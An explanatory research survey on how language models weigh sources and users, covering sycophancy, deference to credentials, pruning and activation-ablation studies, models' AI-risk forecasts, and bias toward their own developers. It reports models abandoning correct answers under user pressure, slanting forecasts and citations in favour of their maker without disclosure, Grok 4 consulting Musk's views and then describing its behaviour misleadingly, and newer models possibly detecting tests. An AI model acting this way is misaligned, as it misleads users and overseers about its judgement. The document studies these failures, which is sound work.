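Much larger name effects appear when the speaker doesn't seem to match the opinion. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral, all since superseded) write 4,800 short statements on 24 disputed topics, from lockdowns to the war in Ukraine. The same models then rated their agreement with each statement under ten conditions: with no author given, and attributed to "a person", to a person from France, China or the United States, to an unspecified language model, and to each of the four models by name.

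Average agreement was above 90% when no author was named. Telling the models that another language model had written a statement changed their ratings by less than one point on average. But when the author was "a person from China", DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement fell by 6 points overall and by 24 points on international relations, where Grok 2's fell by 14 points and o3-mini's by less than 3.

The models' explanations suggest their mistake was to judge whether a statement matched what its stated author would be expected to think, as Germani and Spitale conclude. DeepSeek Reasoner gave 85% agreement to a statement supporting Taiwan's independence when it came from "a person", but 0% when it came from "a person from China", because it expected a Chinese person to accept that Taiwan is part of China. Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favour of universal public healthcare fell from 95% to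 0% when the author was described as American, because the statement didn't fit the American system.

Trusting a statement less because it is out of character for the speaker is close to the opposite of how evidence works. Suppose a chief executive told investors that AI won't replace professionals before 2035. A model that marked the statement down because chief executives don't talk like that would miss the most informative thing about it, which is that it's unexpected from a chief executive. The statements in this study were opinions a few sentences long, not forecasts, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a forty-page essay, but models could still make the same mistake there.

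*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* found a related pattern in six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models rated the credibility of impressive-sounding but meaningless New Age statements attributed to either a particle physicist or a spiritual leader. People in 24 countries had found such statements more credible from the scientist, by 4.34 to 3.69 on a seven-point scale. Each model rated the statements once as itself and once in the role of a survey participant. The spiritual leader was more credible in ten of the twelve comparisons, and the other two were ties.

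The study then replaced the New Age vocabulary with physics terms such as "entropy" and "decoherence", but the statements were still just as meaningless. This time the scientist was rated higher in ten of the twelve comparisons, mostly because the spiritual leader's ratings had dropped. Scientific standing alone can't explain that change, so the models were also giving credit to a speaker for using the expected vocabulary. The study used only two statements of each kind, so other wording might change the result.

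### How far a good record carries

The same study tested something closer to a forecaster's reputation. It described an invented village where two people, Oren and Teo, predict each week whether the river will rise or fall. In a log of 20 weeks, one had been right 18 times and the other 10 times. The model then judged claims that one of them endorsed.

Every model gave more credence to the better forecaster's new predictions about the river, by 16 to 41 points. Someone who took the log at face value would believe the better forecaster 90% of the time and the other 50%, a difference of 40 points. Qwen3.5-27B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close to that difference, while GPT-5, at 19 points, used the record much less than it could have.

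The models also applied the record to questions it didn't cover, such as the cause of a recurring summer fever. Five of the six models gave claims like "the fever comes from the goat pens on the east bank" 18 to 30 points more credence when the better forecaster made them than when the worse one did. That difference seems too large, since skill at predicting water levels is weak evidence of knowing what causes fevers. If models treat human forecasters the same way, a superforecaster's record on elections could count for too much in a dispute about AI. The record mattered much less for supernatural claims, adding at most 6 points when the better forecaster blamed the fever on spirits from the burial ground.

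Models also responded to how the forecaster explained their success. In one version, the better forecaster said they read the river's height from a marked post. In another, they said a river spirit told them what would happen. Crediting the spirit reduced the better forecaster's advantage on natural claims in all six models, by 5 to 18 points. GPT-5 gave slightly less credence to the better forecaster than to the worse one, even though the better forecaster still had 18 correct predictions in the log and the worse one had 10.

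## Agreeing with users, deferring to sources and changing one's mind for good reason

Oren and Teo existed only in a prompt, but in an ordinary chat the person with the opinion is often the user, who will also read the answer. Suppose the user in the two-forecast case claims to be an engineer at an AI company and backs the 2028 date. If the assistant then raises its estimate from 20% to 40%, it may be flattering the user, deferring to an engineer or responding sensibly to new evidence, and we can't tell which from the new number alone.

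### Three terms and three hard cases

Sycophancy is agreeing with the user without good reason, and source deference is adopting a claim because of the source the text attributes it to. Warranted updating is changing an answer in a way that the evidence available at the time justifies, even if the new answer turns out to be wrong.

Deferring to a source can be warranted, because source deference depends on who a claim is attributed to and warrant depends on how far the evidence should move the assistant. Sycophancy is unwarranted by definition, since the term covers only movement beyond what the evidence justifies. If the engineer's remark justifies moving from 20% to 28% and the assistant moves to 40%, the last twelve points are unwarranted.

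An assistant can be polite without changing its forecast, as when it calls the engineer's view thoughtful but stays at 20%. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes a growing distinction between "substantive" sycophancy, where the model's judgement shifts, and "social" sycophancy, which can leave its judgement unchanged.

The definition of sycophancy is hardest to apply when the user really is an expert. Suppose a genuine engineer would back the 2028 date 60% of the time if it were right and 20% of the time if it were wrong. That ratio of 3 would raise the assistant's estimate from 20% to 43%. But anyone can claim to be an engineer. If half the people who do so are pretending, and pretenders would back the date half the time whether or not it was right, the ratio falls to about 1.6 and the estimate to 28%. The warranted estimate is therefore 28% even when this user is telling the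 truth. If the user then explains how the company tests its systems, in detail that a pretender would struggle to invent, the warranted estimate moves towards 43%.

A model can be right to defer to a reliable source even if the source turns out to be mistaken. Suppose a reference work that is right 90% of the time contradicts a model on a four-option question, and that the model's doubts and the source's errors are spread evenly over the other options. A model that was 80% sure of its own answer should switch to the source's answer, with about 66% confidence. A model that was 95% sure should keep its answer but lower its confidence to about 66%. In general, a model should switch when the source is right more often than the model is at that level of confidence.

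Switching to a user's unsupported guess is sycophancy even when the guess is right. Suppose an assistant has good support for answer A but switches to B because a user who knows nothing about the subject has a feeling that it's B, and B is correct. The switch improves the assistant's accuracy, but the same habit would have made it switch to C if the user had guessed C.

### Why luck doesn't count

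In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) judge whether an answer is warranted by looking at the support available when the model gives it. They argue that a model doesn't know the correct answer, so credible evidence will sometimes lead it to a wrong one and a bare assertion will sometimes be true. Grading by the result would hold the model responsible for information it couldn't have used. Contested forecasts also have no known result to grade by.

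Suppose one assistant moves from 20% to 27% after the executive's statement and another moves to 90%. If the forecast comes true, the first gets a Brier score of 0.53 and the second gets 0.01 (lower is better), though the second didn't handle the evidence better. If 27% was the right figure, the first assistant will average about 0.20 over many such forecasts and the second about 0.59. Outcomes can therefore show whether a habit of updating is sound, but only over many forecasts.

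### A verified source and a self-described expert

Kumar and Chopra compared how much eight models deferred to a source and to a user on trivia questions, which the models answered in their own words. In one version, a note said, "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]", where X was wrong. With this note, seven of the models flipped between 45% and 88% of the answers they had got right without it. In another version, a user offered the same wrong answer with the words "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure". The last two columns of the table show how many percentage points each version added to the rate of wrong answers on a separate set of 1,024 questions.

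| Model | Correct answers flipped by the source | Rise in wrong answers, source | Rise in wrong answers, user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 87.5% | 79.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.4% | 79.3 | 20.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 62.9% | 78.1 | 15.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | 34.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.6% | −0.1 | −1.4 |

The other three models distinguished less between the user and the source. The user's effect was 85% as large as the source's in Qwen3.5 and 75% as large in OLMo-3.1, while OLMo-2 responded about equally to both. In all five open models, the hedged note flipped the fewest answers and the "verified" note flipped the most, similar to the earlier finding that higher medical rank shifted answers more.

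Some of these flips may be reasonable. Grok-4.20 got about 91% of the trivia right unaided, so on a typical question it should switch to any source that is right more often than that, as a source somebody had really checked might be. But nothing in the prompt shows that anybody checked this one. Whoever writes a web page can call its contents verified, just as a user can claim to be an expert, yet Grok-4.20 nearly always accepted the first credential and almost ignored the second. Part of the gap may come from the wording, since the source states the answer flatly and the user is only "pretty sure".

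### Removing a direction

Kumar and Chopra then examined the open models' internals to see whether the two kinds of deference use the same mechanism. As a model processes text, each layer represents every piece of the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can treat this list as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a consistent change in the numbers as a direction in that space.

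To find the source direction, they ran a model on many questions with and without the false "verified source" note, averaged the activations for each version, and subtracted one average from the other. They found the user direction the same way, using the self-described expert. To remove a direction, they measured how far the activations extended along it and subtracted that amount while the model was answering:

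h′ = h − (h · v) v,

where h is the list of activations and v is the direction, scaled to length 1. If someone is three miles east and four miles north of home, removing the eastward direction leaves them four miles north. Finally, they counted how often the model still gave the wrong answer.

| Model | Direction removed | Change in following the source (points) | Change in following the user (points) |
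|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | user | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | user | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | user | 0.0 | −33.8 |

Removing the user direction barely affected how often the models followed the source, and removing the source direction made GPT-OSS follow the user slightly more. This suggests that the two behaviours don't come from a single tendency to agree, because removing either direction should then have weakened both. The evidence is weaker for OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced how often the model followed the user at least as much as removing the user direction did.

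The finding rests on these three models. In OLMo-2, removing a direction for the model's general assistant persona worked as well as removing the source direction, so Kumar and Chopra couldn't tell the two apart. In Gemma-4, the direction they found had no reliable effect on its answers.

The separation is surprising because the source and user directions are almost the same, with an angle of only about 8 to 26 degrees between them (a cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.99). Kumar and Chopra suggest that most of each direction represents the fact that *someone* has endorsed an answer, and that the small remainder represents who did. This is their interpretation, but another of their tests supports it. They isolated the part that differs between source and user and added it to the activations without changing the prompt's wording. Shifting a source's claim towards the user signal made models follow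 the claim less, and closed 55–61% of the gap between source and user.

### Opus 5 and Sonnet 5

Shapira and colleagues tested more capable models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and the Terra and Luna versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The researchers took questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and added a sentence backing a plausible wrong option. The models followed professors, textbooks and lookup tools far more often than they followed the user, though they followed a user's unsupported claim more often than an unnamed acquaintance's. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer sided more often with the source.

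If models agree with users to please them, they should agree less when the user will never see the answer. The researchers told the models that only a private grader scoring for correctness would read the answer. The user's false belief still shifted the answers by about as much as before. Separate checks showed that the models had understood who would see the response and could use that information when it mattered. This is evidence against the idea that models calculate on the spot how to flatter the user. It doesn't rule out a habit learned from training on human approval, which could persist even when the user won't see the answer.

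Shapira and colleagues next asked whether models that follow users less also follow good sources less. This time the model had got half the questions wrong, and on those the added sentence backed the correct answer. Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78%. When the answer came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%.

Opus 5 also rejected trustworthy sources about three times in four, though half of those sources' answers were correct. A test of sycophancy alone would miss this and make Opus 5 look much better. Sonnet 5 followed sources 98% of the time, but this gained it little accuracy either, because a model that followed every source in this test would correct all its mistakes and lose all its right answers. Still, the prompts called the sources reliable, so Sonnet 5 was right to follow many of them given the evidence it had.

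Opus 5 may also hold its answers more firmly without being less responsive to claims. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, point out that a flip rate depends on both how strongly a claim pushes a model and how firmly the model held its answer. Suppose a professor's word multiplies the odds of the suggested answer over the model's own by 20. A model that had considered its own answer 9 times as likely as the suggested one will switch, while a model that had considered it 99 times as likely won't, though both gave the professor the same weight.

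Shapira and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing each model with itself. They gave the models system prompts against sycophancy, one of which told the model not to change its answer "merely because the user pushes back". The prompts mentioned only the user, but the models followed both users and credible sources less. Among the frontier models, the two drops had a correlation of 0.87.

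All these answers were single letters, with no written reasoning. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) shows that a model's trade-off between caving in and correcting itself depends on how much it is allowed to write before answering, so Opus 5 might be better at telling good suggestions from bad ones if it could reason through them first.

Recent models resist users' mistaken objections well on some tasks. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), students presented correct work on engineering statics problems and said it was wrong. GPT-6 Astra confirmed that the work was correct 96.5% of the time, Claude Fable 5.1 92.5% and Opus 5 90.5%. A model that never changed its answer would score just as well on that measure, so a fair test also needs correct objections.

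### A thousand weights

To find out why the two behaviours fall together, Shapira and colleagues studied two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They searched the models' billions of parameters, or weights, for the ones that sycophancy depends on.

For each model, they collected 512 cases in which it had given up a correct answer because the user suggested a wrong one or expressed doubt. For each weight *w*, they estimated how much less likely those sycophantic answers would become if the weight were set to zero. The estimate is −*w* × ∂ℓ/∂*w*, where ℓ is the loss, which rises as an answer becomes less probable. They left unchanged the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the 1,000 best remaining candidates, about one in ten million of the model's weights, to zero.

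After the pruning, users' influence flipped 38% of Llama's answers to new questions, down from 57%, and 29% of Qwen's, down from 51%. Setting 1,000 random weights of similar size to zero made almost no difference. The models' general abilities changed little, but the models became less responsive to reliable sources, even though none of the examples used to choose the pruned weights included an outside source. The table shows how much a claim changed the log-odds of the answer it supported, before and after the pruning.

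| Claim added to the question | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer from the user | 5.59 → 3.63 | 16.37 → 9.42 |
| Correct answer from a reliable source | 6.14 → 2.86 | 24.86 → 18.72 |

This did Llama more harm than good, reducing its response to correct sources by 53% and its response to mistaken users by only 35%. Qwen did better, with reductions of 25% and 42% respectively. Both models lost some useful updating, but the size of that loss relative to the benefit differed between them.

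The researchers also repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources. About 30% of the weights this search picked in Qwen, and 39% in Llama, were the same as before. Repeating the original search with fresh examples gave matches of 70% and 85%, roughly the most overlap we could expect between two searches for the same thing. A search based on plain factual recall matched only about 1%. The two behaviours therefore share far more weights than chance would produce, but less than half as many as they would if they were the same.

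### How far the two studies conflict

Kumar and Chopra conclude that deference to sources and agreement with users are separable, while Shapira and colleagues conclude that they share mechanisms. Both can be true, because a model could use separate directions to represent claims made by users and claims made by sources, but the same weights to turn either one's endorsement into a changed answer. Removing one direction would then affect only one behavior, while disrupting the shared weights would affect both.

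Each study also contains evidence for the other's conclusion. In one, the shared weights were a minority of those selected. In the other, Kumar and Chopra took a direction they had fitted on source endorsements and *added* it during long arguments with users. GPT-OSS then gave in 91% of the time instead of 39%, which shouldn't have happened if the direction concerned only sources.

The results still conflict somewhat, since removing the user direction lowered deference to wrong sources by at most 11 points, while pruning for sycophancy considerably weakened the response to sources. The studies used different models and interventions, and neither included the other's test. In particular, Kumar and Chopra didn't check whether their models could still benefit from *correct* sources after removing a direction. Someone could settle much of this by removing the user direction from Qwen3.5 and then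 giving it a reliable source's correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

Deference to sources and agreement with users seem to develop at different stages of training, which suggests that they are partly distinct. Yao and colleagues tested 13 open models at successive stages. Before any training as assistants, every model was already swayed more by a professor than by an unreliable source. But those early models mostly kept their answers when a user merely objected, and every later version gave in more often. When the objection named another answer, most of the later models gave up firmly held answers about as readily as shaky ones. This looks like compliance, because evidence should overturn a shaky belief more easily than a firm one.

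*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reduced sycophancy by disabling certain attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text. It also found that the mechanisms behind sycophancy can differ depending on how the user exerts influence. A single "sycophancy direction" or set of weights may therefore not account for all sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues' sources offered only an answer and a reputation, without reasons. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, supplied evidence, such as the opening of a Wikipedia article. They too found overlapping components inside the models, but the models' behaviour is more encouraging, because Qwen3-8B yielded to pressure about a quarter as often as Llama-3.1-8B and still learned from evidence nearly as well. Under bare pressure from the user,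 Llama abandoned 70.5% of its correct answers and Qwen3 abandoned 17.1%. When given a note with evidence, Llama corrected 60.7% of its wrong answers and Qwen3 corrected 53.7%.

Ma and colleagues also presented the same notes as the user's own opinion, beginning with "I think". With this wording, the share of their mistakes that the four tested models corrected was 7 to 15 points lower. It is reasonable to give a person's recollection slightly less weight than a reference note, because it is less reliable, but much of this evidence was an argument the model could have checked, or facts it may have partly known. The same models also gave in to users who had no evidence.

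### Checking a model against its own figures

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) calculates how far a model should have moved, which a flip rate can't show. It uses the model's own probabilities, so it doesn't need an answer key.

One of their tasks shows a model the start of a dispute between Wikipedia editors and asks how likely it is to end in a personal attack. Suppose the model says 30%. The researchers then introduce a new event, such as one editor accusing the other of not having read the article. Suppose the model thinks this would happen in 60% of disputes that end in an attack and 20% of those that don't. Bayes' rule then requires

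(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 56%.

They next ask the model for its new probability given the event alone, given the event and a named third person's view, and given the event and the same view from the user. Suppose it answers 60% on the event alone, 65% when Maria believes there will be an attack, and 80% when the user believes it. The first answer is already four points too high. Maria's opinion adds five points to it, and the user's adds twenty, fifteen more than Maria's. On the log-odds scale, the difference between the answer with Maria's opinion and the answer with the user's is ln(0.80 / 0.20) − ln(0.65 / 0.35) = 0.77.

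That step measures sycophancy. Maria is included for comparison because anyone's opinion is some evidence, and the model has no reason to think the user judges quarrels better than she does. Averaged over three tasks, the actual step was 0.62 for Llama 3.2 3B, 0.08 for GPT-4o mini and 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-4o mini moved by 0.32 for the third person, so most of its shift did not depend on the opinion being the user's.

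Atwell and colleagues also measured whether the user's opinion moved models further from the answer Bayes' rule required. It usually did when a model had already overreacted to the event, but usually brought the model closer when it had underreacted. A model that said 40% based on the event alone and 55% after hearing the user's opinion would be almost exactly right, but "right for the wrong reason", like the assistant that followed a lucky guess.

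The method tests consistency, so it can't detect a foolish starting point. A model that starts at 1% for no good reason and updates perfectly from there will pass. The required 56% also reflects the accusation but not anyone's opinion about it, so a model that sensibly gave some weight to an expert user's opinion would appear to be wrong.

For the 2028 forecast, the executive's statement can itself be the event. If an assistant starts at 20% and accepts the earlier figures for how likely the executive was to make the statement, its estimate should rise to 27%. If it answers 45% instead, its own figures don't account for the other 18 points, which anyone can check before 2028.

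### When the evidence is on the page

Users also dispute evidence that the assistant has in front of it. In *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to this, using two US National Climate Assessments, which are official reports by large groups of experts. The reports rate confidence in each finding as very high, high, medium or low. Nineteen open models had to give the rating for 770 claims.

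The models saw the claim alone or with more and more of the report: first a summary of the evidence, then a list of research gaps, then the experts' explanation of their confidence. The user stayed neutral, stated a belief, expressed doubt or appealed to authority. In one appeal, the user said that "multiple researchers" had called the evidence limited and asked the model to rate the claim low. This combines the user's wish with a report of what experts think, as when an engineer says that colleagues expect 2028. When the user pushed for a rating, it was always at the end of the scale farthest from the correct one.

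The table shows how often four models gave the experts' rating when the user appealed to authority.

| Model | Claim alone | With evidence | With research gaps too | With the confidence explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.3% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.4% | 26.6% | 29.2% | 56.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.9% | 16.6% | 11.7% | 47.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.3% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 49.6% |

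When they saw only the claim and faced no pressure, Mistral-7B scored 52.9% and Qwen2.5-7B 50.5%. The results in the last column are worse than they look. The confidence explanation uses the same terms as the ratings and so tends to contain the answer, yet the models still gave the experts' rating only about half the time. A user's claim to have consulted anonymous researchers is weak evidence against a named panel's published reasoning, so most of these changes in the models' answers were unwarranted.

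The prompts also ended with the instruction "Please rate it accordingly". Some models may have followed it without treating the user's claim as evidence, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. A model can also appear firm because it ignores what it is given. Gemma-3-270M, the smallest model, scored 54.2% on the bare claims both with and without the appeal to authority. Answering "high" every time would have scored 53.9%, so the model may have been ignoring both the user and the claim it was rating.

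For Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, adding the evidence and then the research gaps made the appeal to authority more effective. Koneru and colleagues suggest that uncertainty on its own makes it easier for a model to reinterpret the evidence in the user's favour. All nineteen models were small, and the exchanges lasted one turn. If leading assistants share this weakness, a user could more easily talk them out of accepting a careful essay that lists its weak points than one that lists none.

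## What assistants say about AI risk and timelines

Assistants also make forecasts without an essay or an executive's date to respond to. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely it was that progress in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". 1,321 researchers had answered the same question in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues. The models had no web access, and Kauk averaged five answers from each.

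| | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

A user who asks three assistants and gets an answer of about 10% from each could easily but wrongly conclude that informed people agree on the figure.

Averaging five answers makes the models look slightly more alike than they are. The standard deviation of single answers would be nearer 6 points, still only about a quarter of the researchers'. More importantly, each researcher gave a personal opinion, while a model trained on the whole debate may report something like the middle of it. Averages vary much less than individual opinions. For example, the average answers of random groups of 100 researchers from the survey would have a standard deviation of only 2.3 points. The models could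 therefore give similar answers even if the text they learned from contained wide disagreement.

The models' prompt also described four ways AI could cause a catastrophe, with examples, and asked which was most likely. The models chose loss of control over AI in 88% of answers. These descriptions may have raised the models' estimates, so the gap between the two medians is hard to interpret.

More expensive models gave higher estimates of the chance of catastrophe. For an otherwise typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at a price of $0.03 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process) to 13.2% at $16. Price is a rough proxy for capability. Models from Chinese developers gave odds of catastrophe about 1.25 times as high as American models did, for example 12% instead of 10%. The evidence for this regional difference is weak, because a joint test of all the regions fell just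 short of statistical significance.

The amount of reasoning barely changed the models' best estimates but changed their uncertainty. Each model also gave a 90% confidence range for the probability. Compared with medium effort, maximum effort raised the top of that range by 2.7 points, and switching reasoning off lowered it by 1.5.

### Why the models agree

The models all gave a figure of about 10%, and it was nearly the same with reasoning switched off as at maximum effort, so it can't come from the reasoning they do before answering. A model may have picked up the conclusion of some argument during training, but in that case it is recalling the conclusion rather than reasoning its way to it.

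Shared training text is a better explanation for the results. Developers train their models on much of the same public writing, which would account for why the estimates are close together, why reasoning hardly changes them, and why American and Chinese models differ so little.

Repeating well-known figures would produce the same pattern. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations. That percentage doesn't measure copying, because a model can repeat a survey's number without mentioning the survey, or mention that experts disagree without using anyone's number. The models also didn't converge on the most obvious figure to copy, the researchers' 5% median for the same question.

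Post-training is another possible cause. After a model's initial training on text, its developer trains it further to behave as an assistant, which may teach it that moderate answers are safer. Almost no model came near Yampolskiy's 99%. The estimates have also grown more alike, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 among later ones. Kauk notes that newer models may share more training text, including published estimates, or have had more similar post-training.

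The data can't distinguish between these last three explanations. Researchers could test the post-training explanation by asking models the question before and after post-training. If the models disagreed widely before post-training, it would be the main cause of the agreement. Researchers could test for copying by training a model on text without any published estimates, but this would be expensive.

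None of the three explains why expensive models give higher estimates. These models may assess the danger more accurately. They may also have retained more of the specialist writing on AI risk, much of which is by people worried about it.

Models disagreed far more in an earlier study. *AI Predicts AGI* (Davide, Torre and colleagues, 2024) asked 16 leading models for the chance of AGI by late 2030 and got answers from 3% to 47.6%, with a median of about 12%. The prompt set a demanding standard for AGI, which included running a multinational company for a year and making record profits, and gave the models a base rate of 1% to start from.

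Nine of the models described their estimates as Bayesian updates from this 1%. One ended at 3%, which takes a likelihood ratio of about 3, and another at 47.6%, which takes a ratio of about 90. Both applied the same rule to the same 1%, so the difference came entirely from how strong they judged the evidence to be. Seven of the 16 models also considered other people's predictions, such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil's date of 2029.

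Davide and colleagues noted that the median was close to a survey result giving a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2027, and took this as evidence that models can forecast about as well as people. But the figures have different dates and definitions, and models could have produced the same match just by repeating the survey result from their training data.

### When the question mentions the model's maker

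*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's forecast changes when the user mentions the model's developer in passing. In one experiment, the user shares a post by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of language models, who argues that they won't lead to AGI. The post ends by tagging one of six AI companies, such as Anthropic or Google. The user then asks for the probability that AGI will arrive through language models by 2035. The tag shouldn't affect the answer, because it gives no information about when AGI will arrive and the question covers AGI built by any company.

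In a companion experiment, the user is thinking of investing in one of the six companies and asks how likely the "AI bubble" is to pop within five years. Six models each gave 21,000 answers in each experiment, spread over three wordings of the question. The table compares each model's average answer when the prompt named its own maker with its average when the prompt named one of the other five companies. A positive number means the answers were more favourable to the maker.

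| Model | Rise in chance of AGI (points) | Fall in chance of the bubble popping (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −3.9 | −1.2 |

The Claude models favoured Anthropic in both experiments, the GPT models were neutral and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. The wording of the question mattered a great deal. Opus 4.7 raised its AGI estimate by 1.4 points in the formal version and by 6.0 in the casual one. The casual rise is nearly as large as the seven points the executive's statement justified in the two-forecast case, although a tag on somebody else's post justifies no rise.

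The bubble results are harder to interpret than the AGI results. A model might reasonably read the bubble question, but not the AGI question, as asking whether that particular company is a good investment. Some of Gemini's reasoning discussed Google's own strengths and weaknesses, which could largely explain its lean against Google.

Users would have had trouble noticing the bias. In the AGI experiment, the models' reasoning and answers mostly didn't mention a conflict of interest. In the bubble experiment, the Claude models often mentioned one, with remarks such as "I need to acknowledge that I work for Anthropic", but they rarely indicated whether it had affected the number they gave. A user who reads such a remark might assume the model has already corrected for the bias.

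Betley and colleagues warn against using these results to rank companies. They developed most of their tests on Claude models, which makes those models look worse by comparison. A model with no gap may also have no preference for its maker, in which case the test can't show whether it would keep a preference out of its answers.

A model's choice of evidence can also favour its maker. In another of their experiments, a user with an interesting job is offered better-paid but duller work at another company, and asks only for research papers on how much interesting work matters. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how employees can make dull jobs more meaningful in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. A user who looked up the paper would find nothing wrong with the citation. An assistant asked for research on AI timelines could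 slant its answer in the same way without stating a date.

### Grok's searches for Musk's opinions

The clearest public case of an assistant consulting one person's opinion because of who he is came in July 2025, when Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's views. The data scientist Jeremy Howard, who first documented the behaviour, asked Grok about Israel and Palestine, and 54 of its 64 citations concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025).

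Grok displays a log of its reasoning. When Willison asked for a one-word answer on which side it supported, the log showed a search through Musk's posts, with the comment that his stance "could provide context, given his influence". Grok answered "Israel". For another user, it looked up its own previously reported positions instead and answered "Palestine".

The reason in the log was Musk's influence, a form of prestige. Nothing in the log suggested that he knew more about the conflict than other people.

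Users saw Grok look for Musk's views on abortion and immigration but not on the best type of mango, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025). When the news agency AFP asked about New York's mayoral election, Grok noted that one candidate's proposals "could conflict with Elon's vision", as eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* reports. When AFP asked whether Grok's programming included instructions to consult Musk, it replied that this was "not a default or mandated step". The reply was accurate about Grok's written instructions, but it would have misled anyone who wanted to know what Grok actually did.

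Those instructions told Grok to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy and didn't mention Musk. Willison's best guess was close to xAI's later explanation, that Grok turned to its owner's views when a user asked for its own. MarketBeat's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions* quotes two other explanations. The computer scientist Talia Ringer thought that Grok interpreted a question about whom it supported as one about whom xAI's leaders supported. Tim Kellogg, an AI architect at a software company, thought the behaviour was "baked into the core of Grok", and that the attempt to build a maximally truthful AI had somehow taught it that its values must match Musk's.

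One small test supports the first two explanations. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok ran five searches and produced a table of arguments for each side, even though he had requested a one-word answer. This suggests that Grok had searched for Musk's views because it was asked for its own opinion. The test doesn't show whether Grok was adopting Musk's opinion or had misread the question.

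xAI first added a note to Grok's instructions saying that forming preferences from its developers' public statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI". The note promised a fix to the underlying model, which suggests that xAI thought the problem lay at least partly in the model itself. The instruction to rely on "independent analysis" followed within days.

If a user asks when AI will outperform professionals, Grok can reasonably look up Musk's prediction. He runs an AI company, so his date is weak evidence, like the executive's. Grok would be wrong to look up only Musk's date, or to trust it more than a rival's because Musk owns the company that made Grok. Users caught Grok looking up Musk's views in 2025 because it had to run a search. A model that had learned Musk's date in training could rely on it with no visible sign.

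### Telling bias from honest agreement

A developer has a stake in what people believe about AI, and its assistant answers questions about AI for millions of people. If the assistant's forecast is close to the developer's, the assistant may be biased, or it may have reached the same view from the same evidence. Suppose a biased assistant would come within five points of the developer's figure 90% of the time, and an honest one would do so 60% of the time because it draws on the same research. The likelihood ratio in favour of bias is then only 1.5, so agreement alone is weak evidence of bias.

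Comparing several companies' models on the same material is more informative. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They measured how much more favourable each company's models were to their own maker than other models were, after allowing for how favourable each model was in general and how damaging each story was. A score of 1 would mean a company's models were always entirely favourable to it and entirely unfavourable to the others. xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. They found no evidence of partiality in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

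These results broadly match those of the AGI and bubble experiments for Anthropic and Google, but not for OpenAI, whose models showed no favouritism in those experiments. The news stories attacked the companies directly, which may bring out a bias that a passing mention doesn't. At all four companies whose models showed favouritism, the newest model showed the least. Newer models may be fairer, or they may be better at detecting tests.

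The same design would work for forecasts. Suppose the heads of companies A and B each publish a detailed case for the same 2028 forecast, and A's assistant gives that forecast 35% after reading A's case and 25% after reading B's. Testing B's assistant would help show whether A's assistant is favouring its maker. If B's assistant gives the same figures, A's case is probably just more convincing. If it gives 25% after A's case and 35% after B's, each assistant is favouring its own maker.

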